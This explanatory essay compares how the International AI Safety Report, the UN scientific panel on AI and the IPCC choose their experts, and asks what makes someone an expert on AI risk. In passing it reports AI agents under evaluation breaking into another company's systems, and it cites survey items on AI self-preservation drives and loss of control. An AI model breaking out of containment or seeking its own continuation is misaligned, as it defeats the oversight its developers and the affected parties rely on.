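# Who counts as an expert in scientific panels on AI risk

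## The panels and how their members are chosen

A scientific assessment is a report that synthesises and judges existing research for policymakers, without doing new research or prescribing policy. Two international bodies now write such assessments of artificial intelligence (AI). The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) after hosting a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United Nations General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the UN Panel) in August 2025. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. He is a Canadian computer scientist who received the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing.

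Panels like these are older than AI policy. According to a UK government press release, one inspiration for the Safety Report's guiding principles was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose volunteer authors assess climate research for its member governments.

Governments want assessments of AI because they have to make decisions before the evidence has settled. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the Safety Report, call this an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave a society open to serious harm. The UN Panel described the same problem in a July 2026 press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Governments also want assessments because knowledge of AI is unequal, as few states have a frontier AI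 industry of their own to learn from. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* presents simultaneous publication to all member states as a way for countries at any level of technology to negotiate on an equal footing.

An assessment depends on its authors' judgement about which studies deserve weight, how to interpret conflicting results and how confidently to state a finding. They have unusual latitude in AI because the field moves faster than peer review. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), authors may use sources that have not been peer reviewed if they judge them to be of high quality. The choice of authors is also political. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*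 that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed. The two panels balance these needs differently.

### The Safety Report

According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 30 nations agreed at Bletchley to build a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio to deliver the report and placed the secretariat in its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The UK agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until the report has a suitable long-term international home. By 2026, staff at Mila, the Quebec research institute Bengio founded, shared the secretariat's work.

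An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul, and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before another in Paris. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India, as the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Publishing once a year had already proved too slow. In his foreword to the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), issued in October 2025, Bengio wrote that significant changes can occur within months and sometimes weeks. That update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and a second update in November covered technical safeguards and risk management.

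People in several roles contribute to each edition. Their powers are very unequal, and the Chair has the most. Under the rules of February 2024, the Chair makes the final decisions on the report's scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, including the wording of the final version. Those rules applied to the first report and called for a review before any later one, but the 2026 edition has the same basic structure.

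Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers for the 2026 edition: two lead writers (Stephen Clare, who works independently, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria), three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Most work at universities, think tanks or research organisations, and none lists a frontier AI developer as an affiliation. Under the 2024 rules, the Chair appoints writers "from a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise", and the secretariat handles recruitment and offers advice. The rules mention no open call and set no quota for discipline, country or gender, so in practice the Chair and the people around him choose writers by their own judgement.

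The Chair also appoints the senior advisers, who guide the writers and comment on the draft. The 24 advisers for 2026 include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson.

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each participating state nominates one person, as do the European Union (EU), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the UN, and under the 2024 rules nomination alone is enough for a seat. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, updated in July 2025, lists members for 31 of the 33 seats. Four of the 31 are listed as professors or academics. Many of the others held posts in ministries or public agencies, including France's national coordinator for AI and a deputy general counsel at the US Department of Commerce. Japan nominated the chief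 technology officer of Sony. Nominees do not have to be researchers in the field, though some are.

The panel has little power. Its members "provided technical feedback only", according to the 2026 edition. The 2024 rules direct the Chair and secretariat to seek consensus among them. If that fails, the Chair decides, so a government cannot block a sentence, though members who still disagree may have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix. Governments can also drop out. The United States had a nominee in July 2025 but is not among the 29 nominating states named in the 2026 edition.

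Outside reviewers are the last group. Subject specialists read early drafts, and then representatives of industry and civil society, the senior advisers and the Expert Advisory Panel review the consolidated text. The 2026 acknowledgements list 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and about 30 civil society organisations. The writers and the Chair adopt the comments they consider appropriate.

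According to the 2026 edition, the writing team, led by the Chair, jointly had full discretion over the content, whereas the 2024 rules give the Chair alone the final say. The difference would matter only if Bengio and his writers disagreed. The rules provide for footnotes recording dissent by members of the Expert Advisory Panel, but not by writers.

### The UN Panel

The Safety Report began with the governments that the UK had invited to Bletchley. The UN Panel is meant to provide assessments on behalf of the whole UN membership. The idea came from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that the Secretary-General convened in 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue at which governments would discuss the panel's findings. Member states took up both proposals in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024,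 and the General Assembly settled the details by consensus on 26 August 2025.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, gives the UN Panel 40 members, who serve in their personal capacity for three years. They must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and may add thematic briefs as they see fit. Military uses of AI are outside their remit.

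Paragraph 3 contains the selection criteria. It asks the Secretary-General to launch an open call with published criteria and then to recommend 40 people to the Assembly on the basis of:

- "outstanding expertise in artificial intelligence and related fields";
- "an interdisciplinary perspective";
- "geographical and gender balance".

The Secretary-General must also take into account candidates from countries at varying levels of technological development, including developing countries, and give "due consideration" to nominations from member states. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and employees of the UN system may not serve.

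Only the limits on nationality and affiliation are easy to check. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page shows 37 nationalities among the 40 members, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. Princeton University and ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, each appear in two biographies. Two is the maximum in both cases. The selection criteria leave much more room for judgment. They cover both the expertise of each candidate and the balance of the whole group, but the resolution has no rule for trading one against the other when the strongest remaining candidate would make the group less balanced. It also does not define expertise or specify which fields are "related". "An interdisciplinary perspective" could require each member to work across fields, or only require the 40 to cover many fields between them.

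Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest with their nomination, including any financial, professional or personal interests that may affect their impartiality. Those the Assembly appoints must keep their disclosures current. The resolution does not require these disclosures to be published or state what kind of conflict should rule a candidate out.

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, it drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, so roughly one applicant in 65 got a seat. The FAQ says that candidates were first assessed on expertise and that the other criteria then shaped the final list. It gives no scores or weights, so outsiders cannot tell how many applicants passed the expertise assessment or how much the other criteria changed the final list. The Secretary-General recommended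 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, in a vote that drew objections. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, with members from all five UN regional groups.

Under Resolution 79/325, the panel's members choose two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who co-founded the news site Rappler and shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. A secretariat under Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, supports the panel and includes staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

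The members had about four months to prepare a report for the first global dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. Their preliminary report, published on 1 July, covers seven domains, from AI science and economic effects to human rights and child safety. A more comprehensive report should follow in 2027, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. The members released their first thematic brief on 21 September, as an advance unedited version, while world leaders were gathering in New York. It examines how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, that summer, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains.

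### The two procedures side by side

| | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | The Chair and secretariat look for writers; states, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate the Expert Advisory Panel | Individuals apply through an open call; member states may also nominate |
| Who appoints | The UK commissioned the Chair; the Chair appoints writers and senior advisers | The General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation; the members elect their co-chairs |
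| Who writes | 33 writers under the Chair (2026 edition) | The 40 members, who may consult outside experts informally |
| Who approves | The Chair; members of the Expert Advisory Panel may record dissent | No approval by the UN; resolution 79/325 sets no rule for agreement among members |
| Term | No fixed term for the Chair or writers; the 2024 rules call for a review of the Expert Advisory Panel's membership after each summit | Three years |
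| Scope | General-purpose AI, and since 2026 only "emerging risks" at the frontier of capabilities | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |

The main difference is the stage at which governments are involved. Under the UN procedure, governments appoint the members but have no formal control over the text after that. For the Safety Report, they do not vote on the writers but send nominees to comment on drafts. In both cases, experts decide the final wording and no government can veto a finding.

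The two bodies are formally separate, and the 2026 Safety Report narrowed its scope partly to complement the UN's work, but their people overlap more than you would expect from their procedures. Besides Bengio, the UN Panel includes Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, both senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel in the July 2025 list. Gill, who coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, held the UN's own seat on that list. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two groups with no members in common.

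Neither arrangement is permanent. The UK government committed to Bengio as Chair only through 2025, but he also led the 2026 edition. That edition was still the latest in early October 2026, and no successor had been announced. The General Assembly may reconsider the UN Panel's terms of reference at a review in its 2027–28 session, before the first members finish their three-year terms.

The debate on both bodies includes four disputes about how members are chosen. The first is over disciplines, because most of the UN Panel's members come from computer science and neighbouring technical fields, while philosophy, journalism and the study of childhood have about one member each. The second is over industry ties, because the UN Panel includes employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and because Ahmed (2026) alleged close links between the panel and donors who financed OpenAI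 and Anthropic in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. The third is over whether nationality is enough for geographic representation, given that members from Senegal, Nigeria, Egypt and Iran hold their posts at universities in North America and Europe. The fourth is over whether different experts reading the same research would have assessed different risks.

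## What makes someone an expert on AI risk

All four disputes depend on the assumption that whoever chooses a panel can tell who is an expert. No degree or licence establishes that someone is an expert on AI risk, and sociologists and philosophers disagree about what expertise is in any field. Some treat it as an ability that people gain by doing the work, some as a stock of true beliefs and the skill to use them, and others as a status that clients and institutions confer.

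### Three accounts of expertise

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, drew on their own experience as sociologists who study scientists. A sociologist who joins a group of physicists starts with no expertise in physics. Over time, the sociologist may gain interactional expertise, which is enough knowledge to discuss the work competently with the physicists, but rarely gains contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the physics.

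Neither kind of expertise requires a certificate. The paper's main example comes from Cumbria in north-west England, where fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills. The local sheep farmers knew how their animals and the rainwater behaved there, and farmers in the area had kept sheep near a nuclear plant for decades. Government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans regard the farmers as a second group of specialists, whose knowledge the scientists should have added to their own.

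By the same reasoning, Collins and Evans group scientists with the general public on questions outside the scientists' specialism, because what they know about distant fields comes mostly from simplified accounts. A Turing Award winner would therefore have little authority in a discussion of labour markets. Having something at stake does not make a person an expert either. If London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms, they would have gained the owners' right to a say, but the farmers would still have had the expertise.

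In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) examines how an outsider who cannot judge a subject can choose between rival experts. Diplomats voting on the UN Panel's members were in much the same position. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, well beyond what most people have, and can use it to answer new questions. He calls someone whom others merely believe to meet that standard a "reputational" expert.

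He also separates a field's primary questions from its secondary ones. Whether AI agents will escape human control would be a primary question. The secondary questions would be what evidence bears on it and how leading researchers assess that evidence. An expert in the strong sense knows a great deal about both kinds of question. Someone who knows the evidence and the debate thoroughly but reaches the wrong answer is an expert only in a weak sense.

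An outsider can use five kinds of evidence, according to Goldman: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, the appraisals of third parties (including credentials), signs of bias, and past success. Officials sorting through 2,600 applications can hardly stage debates between the candidates, so they probably have to lean on credentials and reputation. Counting supporters is less reliable than it looks. Suppose that expert X believes a hypothesis H. On Goldman's analysis, learning that Y believes it too strengthens the case only if

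P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

According to Goldman's principle, a follower who would repeat an expert's view whether it was true or false adds no evidence for it. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that the principle does not hold in general because the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption.

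Grundmann (2016) argues in *The Problem of Expertise in Knowledge Societies* that experts advise clients who have decisions to make, and that mainly those clients judge them. He therefore rejects the idea that expertise is simply something a person possesses, and quotes an earlier author who called expertness "an ascribed quality, a badge" that only a client can give. In this sense, a scientist who never advises anyone would have knowledge but not expertise. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and public policy, told the podcast Social Science Bites (2022) that an expert is a person "qualified in particular ways", and that a qualification also marks the limits of what someone knows.

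The status account describes well how a panel's members come to have authority. The General Assembly's vote gave 40 people a standing that the unsuccessful applicants lack, however much those applicants know. The account is less useful to the officials who draw up the list, because telling them that experts are whoever they appoint doesn't help them choose. *Expertise Explained* raises another objection to purely social views, which is that if expertise is only recognition, a fraud who fools everybody is an expert. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* describes a middle position that defines experts by their capacity to help laypeople with questions of knowledge. This defines expertise in relation to a client, but the client's recognition doesn't make someone an expert.

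### What "AI expert" can mean

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its members' backgrounds under three headings: core technical AI expertise; applied AI, safety and infrastructure; and policy, ethics and impact. For judging risk, it is more useful to ask what a person can do. An "AI expert" may be able to:

- build AI systems, which includes designing, training and improving them;
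- evaluate them, by testing what a finished system can do and how it fails;
- understand a domain where they do harm, such as medicine or childhood;
- forecast, by estimating how likely an event is before anyone knows the outcome.

One person may have several of these abilities, but practicing one does not teach the others. Even someone who can build a system may not be able to evaluate it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert. An engineer who makes a model more accurate may not know how a hospital might misuse it, and a doctor who does know may have no idea how fast models will improve. None of the UN's headings mentions forecasting.

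### The argument from building AI

One case for filling a panel with technical researchers is that the people who build AI know its risks best. The argument needs four premises:

1. Building AI systems gives people knowledge of how the systems work that nobody else has.
2. The risks depend mainly on how the systems work.
3. People who understand current systems can judge what later ones will do.
4. Builders will report what they know without distorting it.

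Few researchers, however, build whole systems. Field surveyed 111 people who research or work with machine learning and found that 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard type of statistical model. Carlos Coello Coello, a computer scientist on the UN Panel, designs optimisation algorithms inspired by biology, which takes different skills from training a large language model. Still, someone who has built one kind of AI knows from experience what technical work involves and can follow other builders more easily than an outsider can. Collins and Evans call this referred expertise and say the managers of large scientific projects have it, but they warn against extending it to fields far from a scientist's own.

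Knowing how a technology works is less useful when the harm depends on how people use it. The scientists in Cumbria understood radiation, but the right treatment of the sheep also depended on the grazing and the rainwater. One of Field's respondents wrote that catastrophic risk stems from slow harms to society, such as fake news and growing inequality, rather than from rogue AI. Specialists in media or labour are better placed to judge those harms. Other risks depend on the technology itself. To explain how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems, for example, a panel needs people who know how companies train and contain agents.

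The step from current systems to later ones is the hardest to defend. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher whom Field cites, contrasts an engineering approach to AI safety, which starts from problems in existing systems, with a philosophical approach, which reasons about the limit of very advanced systems. Experience building AI systems supports the engineering approach, which Steinhardt describes as both in touch with present technology and anchored on it. If later systems differ in kind, that experience may mislead. A builder could answer that engineers at least find out when they are wrong, while nobody can yet test claims about systems that do not exist.

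Builders may also have reasons to play down what they know. Goldman cites a 1999 article on research into new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap gives an outsider a reason for caution, although companies may sponsor more promising drugs. Many people who build AI work at universities, though. Company employees may be the only people with the facts about an unreleased model, but a panel can ask them for those facts without giving them a seat, much as the Safety Report sends its drafts to companies for review.

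The argument therefore supports giving builders some panel seats, especially for risks that arise inside the technology, but it does not show that they are the best judges of AI risk in general.

### Four members of the UN Panel

The official biographies of four UN Panel members do not present building AI models as their main work, which makes them useful test cases.

Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is a journalist and a professor at Columbia University. On Collins and Evans's account, her contributory expertise is in reporting and running a news site, which bears on how false information reaches the public. Her biography on the panel's site also presents her as an advocate for press freedom and human rights. Advocating for a cause is not a form of expertise, and neither is owning the sheep in Collins and Evans's example.

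Ressa's profession may matter more for chairing the panel. Collins and Evans think experts from different fields sometimes need a translator, who must have interactional expertise in each field and a further skill that they associate with journalists, teachers and novelists. Ressa's career is good evidence of that further skill, but her biography does not show whether she can discuss machine learning competently with researchers.

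Sonia Livingstone is the clearest case of domain expertise. She studies children's rights in digital settings at the London School of Economics and has published 23 books, and child safety is among the panel's subjects. She does very well on Goldman's test of third-party appraisal because she is a fellow of the British Academy and has six honorary doctorates. An outsider can infer from these honours that other scholars respect her work, but not how well she would judge a claim about cyberattacks. Collins and Evans would place her with the public on that topic.

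Melahat Bilge Demirköz's expertise on AI risk is less clear. She is a professor of physics at the Middle East Technical University in Türkiye and directs a centre that measures, simulates and analyses radiation in space, partly with AI models. She has contributory expertise in physics and experience of using AI, but her biography mentions neither the evaluation of AI systems nor a field in which they do harm. Her seat would be difficult to justify on Collins and Evans's account if the panel assessed only risk, but the UN Panel also assesses the opportunities of AI, and a physicist who works with AI models can judge claims about their value to science.

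Bilal Mateen trained as a physician and is now chief AI officer at PATH, a global health organisation. He has led a portfolio of more than $250 million in digital health and AI research and implementation. A medical degree alone would be weak evidence of expertise on AI, but leading that portfolio makes the case much stronger, because someone in that position sees which projects work and which fail. Part of his knowledge is a manager's referred expertise, and its value depends on how closely he has worked on such projects himself.

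By Grundmann's standard, all four took on the role of expert when the General Assembly appointed them, so the status account cannot separate the strong cases from the doubtful ones. The other two accounts can, but a biography of two or three sentences gives little evidence, and the full applications may contain more.

### How far AI experts agree about existential risk

Technical expertise is not enough to settle how dangerous AI is, since technical experts give very different answers. Field contrasts two computer scientists: Yampolskiy, who has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

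To find out what explains such differences, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% replied. They rated how well they knew eight concepts, four from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements of belief about AI. None of the statements required them to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

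For six of the statements, the table gives the share of all respondents who agreed and the average answer in each professional group, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
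|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
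| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of belief. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that may escape their control. The broad agreement that researchers should be concerned hides part of this dispute. While 77% agreed with that statement, 43% thought the risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

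Field favours the explanation that many sceptics do not know the research on AI safety. Some 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the concept better were less likely to think the risks overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation may also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

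Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. He found no significant effect on opinions from any of them. Reading a short text is not the same as knowing a body of research, but the result gives little support to the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments.

The safety researchers are the weakest part of the sample. They made up about 9% of it, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that they come from only seven people. The safety concepts in the survey also came from the theoretical literature closest to these researchers' work. A scholar of childhood might know none of these terms and still understand the risks to children better than any respondent. The paper dates from February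 2025, and Field cautions that breakthroughs can change expert opinion rapidly, so the levels of agreement may have changed a lot since.

In an older survey, estimates of the risk from AI varied widely between groups of respondents. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents assumed that such machines would exist and assigned probabilities to five possible outcomes for humanity, the worst being an existential catastrophe. The average probability of that outcome was 24% among participants in two linked conferences on AGI, 18% among those at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 8% among highly cited AI authors, and 6% among members of the Greek AI association.

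The average over all replies was 18%. It would have been about 14% if each group had counted equally, because the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Response rates ranged from 65% at the AGI conferences to 10% in the Greek association. Müller and Bostrom describe the difference in estimates as one between theoretical and technical groups, and they count the AGI participants as theoretical. But they also say that the vast majority of those participants did technical work, so groups with technical experience gave both the highest and the lowest estimates.

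### Forecasting and seats on a panel

These estimates cannot all be close to the truth, and it is hard to find out which are. Goldman suggests that a track record may be the best evidence available to an outsider. This works when anyone can eventually check a specialist's predictions. For example, only a specialist can say today whether a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there will be able to check on the day. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do by a certain year can be checked in the same way, but a forecast of human extinction cannot be checked in time to be useful.

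Some forecasts about AI can already be checked. Müller and Bostrom recount a poll from the early 1970s of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which a minority expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, a deadline that passed in the early 1990s. At a 2006 conference with many prominent AI researchers, 41% of those who answered thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought it would take more than 50 years. Six or seven years later, respondents to Müller and Bostrom's own survey gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of machines that could do most human jobs. The questions differ too much to measure a trend or rank the groups, but eminence in the field evidently did not lead to agreement or reliable dates.

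Neither panel exists to make such forecasts. Someone may be good at assessing other people's research despite being a poor forecaster, while a good forecaster may lack the patience or background for that work. A panel can also assess forecasts as it would any other evidence, without appointing forecasters.

Beliefs about the size of the risk are also a poor test for a panel seat. Excluding everyone who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated would have removed 43% of Field's respondents. His findings on familiarity are more relevant, because a member who assesses research on loss of control has to know that research or learn it quickly, and a reputation in machine learning does not guarantee either.

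For this work, a panel member mainly needs what Goldman calls expertise in the weak sense. Someone can be wrong about whether AI agents will escape human control and still give a fair account of the evidence and of what other researchers make of it. Selectors can judge this ability more easily than they can judge who is right, for instance by reading a candidate's review articles.

Members also have to work across fields. Collins and Evans argue that two groups can combine their knowledge even if only one has interactional expertise in the other's field, but that group must then take responsibility for combining it. If Livingstone and a machine-learning researcher drafted a passage on children's use of chatbots, at least one of them would need to be able to follow the other's research. It is hard to tell from their published biographies which one could.

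## How the IPCC selects authors, and whether AI panels should copy it

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and it has assembled teams of experts ever since. It publishes much more about how it does this than either AI panel does. The IPCC has 195 member governments and three working groups, each of which writes one volume of every assessment report. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and how people can adapt to them, and Working Group III how to limit it. The IPCC finished its sixth assessment in March 2023 and is now working on its seventh.

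People who propose "an IPCC for AI" may mean the IPCC's way of choosing authors, its long cycle of drafting and review, or its rule that governments approve the summary. A new panel could adopt any one of these without the others.

### From outline to author team

Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), a report begins with a scoping meeting, where invited experts draft an outline. The member governments then decide whether they want the report and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget, all before anyone selects the authors. They agreed on the outlines for the seventh assessment in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025.

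The IPCC then asks governments and observer organisations for nominations. Observer organisations are outside bodies, governmental or not, that it has admitted to its sessions. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, explains that would-be authors apply through their country's "national focal point", often a ministry of the environment or a meteorological office, which assesses the applications and forwards some of them. The IPCC's statistics cover only the names it receives, so they don't show whom the focal points did not forward. A government could most easily keep a critic out at this stage, but an observer organisation can nominate the same person, and the selectors may add experts whom they know through their publications.

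Each working group has a bureau, a committee that the member governments elect, and the bureau chooses the authors. It must aim for teams that reflect:

- "the range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views and expertise";
- geographical representation, with at least one person and normally two or more from developing countries;
- a mixture of people with and without experience of the IPCC;
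- gender balance.

The first criterion is a range of views as well as a range of expertise. Resolution 79/325 does not mention differing views within a discipline.

The IPCC's *Report by the Working Group Bureaux* (2018) describes how Working Group I applied the criteria for the sixth assessment. The group had 911 complete nominations for a report with 12 chapters and a regional atlas. Each member of the bureau chose up to five nominees per chapter and noted which points of the outline each nominee could cover. Support staff analysed every nominee's fields and recent publications and collected citation measures such as the h-index, which is the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each.

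The staff then merged the picks into a preliminary list and marked the gaps and overlaps. The two co-chairs used it to propose a team for each chapter, and explained their reasons and compromises in writing. Other members could ask for changes, but if they wanted to add or remove someone, they were expected to suggest a swap that kept the team balanced where possible. Nominees whom nobody had picked stayed at the bottom of each chapter's sheet in case a gap opened. The whole bureau approved the final list by consensus in Geneva in January 2018.

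Neither the IPCC nor the UN has a formula for how much expertise it may give up for balance. But an IPCC bureau makes that decision one seat at a time and against a chapter outline, so if it drops a specialist in sea level, it can see which part of which chapter loses expertise. The officials who drew up the UN's list had 40 seats and a broad mandate, but no agreed chapters to check their choices against.

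The bureau fills three roles:

- Coordinating lead authors take overall responsibility for a chapter and for issues that cut across several chapters.
- Lead authors produce its sections by synthesising the literature and revise them in response to comments.
- Review editors do no drafting. They check that the authors have given every substantive comment proper consideration and that the text reflects genuine controversies.

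A chapter of the seventh assessment's Working Group III volume usually has two coordinating lead authors, two review editors and 10 to 21 authors. They can enlist contributing authors, who supply text or data on narrow points.

Under the IPCC's procedures, a lead author must have a proven ability to develop text that faithfully represents the contributions of many other experts, but does not have to write original text. This requirement comes close to Goldman's weak sense of expertise, which does not require a person to be right. The Safety Report has no equivalent of a review editor to check how its writers and Chair handle comments.

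### Who gets chosen

The table compares the last three assessments. The figures for the seventh come from an IPCC announcement in August 2025. The number of nominations for the fifth comes from an IPCC factsheet (2021), and the other figures come from an IPCC announcement (2018). "Authors" includes review editors.

| | Fifth assessment | Sixth assessment | Seventh assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 3,598 | 2,858 | 3,771 |
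| Authors chosen | 829 | 721 | 664 |
| Countries | More than 80 | 90 | 111 |
| From developing countries and economies in transition | 37% | 44% | 51% |
| Women | 21% | 33% | 46% |
| New to the IPCC | 68% | 53% | About 62% |

The last figure for newcomers is the sum of the counts in the IPCC's *Report by Working Group I* (2025), *Report by Working Group II* (2025) and *Report by Working Group III* (2025). It is approximate because Working Groups I and II define "new" as never having been an author or review editor, while Working Group III does not define it. The nomination totals count some people more than once, since a scientist can be a candidate for several working groups. Author numbers also change during an assessment, and the 2021 factsheet gives 743 for the sixth assessment.

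The working groups publish figures for both nominees and authors, so outsiders can see what the bureaux changed. In the seventh assessment, the bureaux raised the share of women from 38% of nominations to 46% of the people chosen. The share from developing countries and economies in transition rose only from 49% to 51%, so most of the geographical balance was already there in the nominations. The working groups had helped to run almost 20 webinars for different regions and for Indigenous peoples before nominations closed, which may have contributed to that balance.

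Selection rates differed widely between regions, which the overall geographical figure does not show. In Working Groups I and II together, 23% of African nominations led to a place, compared with 15% of European and 11% of Asian ones. Asia supplied so many nominations that a bureau seeking regional balance could accept only a relatively small share.

Experience made an even larger difference. In the same two groups, about 37% of nominees who had already served as an author or review editor were selected, compared with 13% of those who had not. Most authors are newcomers only because most nominees were. Past service is good evidence that someone can do this kind of work, so the gap does not prove favouritism. But people who were selected early have kept an advantage, and an AI panel that reappoints its first members would create the same one.

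### The 2010 review and later criticism

A crisis strongly influenced the IPCC's procedures. Its 2007 report contained a false statement about the melting of Himalayan glaciers. The InterAcademy Partnership's *InterAcademy Council report recommends fundamental reform* describes a wider controversy over the reports' accuracy and the panel's impartiality on climate policy. In March 2010, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and IPCC chair Rajendra Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, a multinational group of science academies, for a review.

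The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) examined the IPCC's processes and procedures, not its scientific conclusions. According to PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010), the review called for an overhaul of management, more transparency, more room for alternative views and a stronger communications policy. One recommendation was an executive committee that could act on the panel's behalf. These recommendations mostly address how an institution runs and checks its work, and less who should be on the author teams.

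The IPCC changed its rules over the next two years. In May 2011 it adopted a protocol for handling alleged errors. It covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had. If the authors deny that there is an error and an initial review disagrees with them, the case can go to an independent committee of at least three experts who had no part in drafting the chapter. When the people involved cannot agree on a correction, the IPCC can publish a "Contested Erratum", which reports the claim and leaves it for a later assessment. In Kampala that November, the IPCC (2011) made decisions on the quality of the review process, anonymous expert review and the sessions at which governments approve summaries.

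The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after a dispute over its impartiality. It counts this policy among three protections against special interests, along with the choice of author teams and repeated rounds of review. It says it has checked the nominations of all 664 people appointed to the seventh assessment. For the sixth, it announced the names for Working Group III before its checks were complete.

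The policy lets people from interested industries serve as authors. The IPCC says that experts from industry "bring a valuable perspective". In the seventh assessment, Tandon found five authors from the King Abdullah Petroleum Studies and Research Center in Saudi Arabia and one employee of Saudi Aramco, the oil company. All of them must have passed the IPCC's check, so a job in or near the oil industry does not in itself disqualify an author. The UN Panel's candidates also had to disclose their interests, but the IPCC's example shows that a disclosure rule does little to determine whom a panel may appoint.

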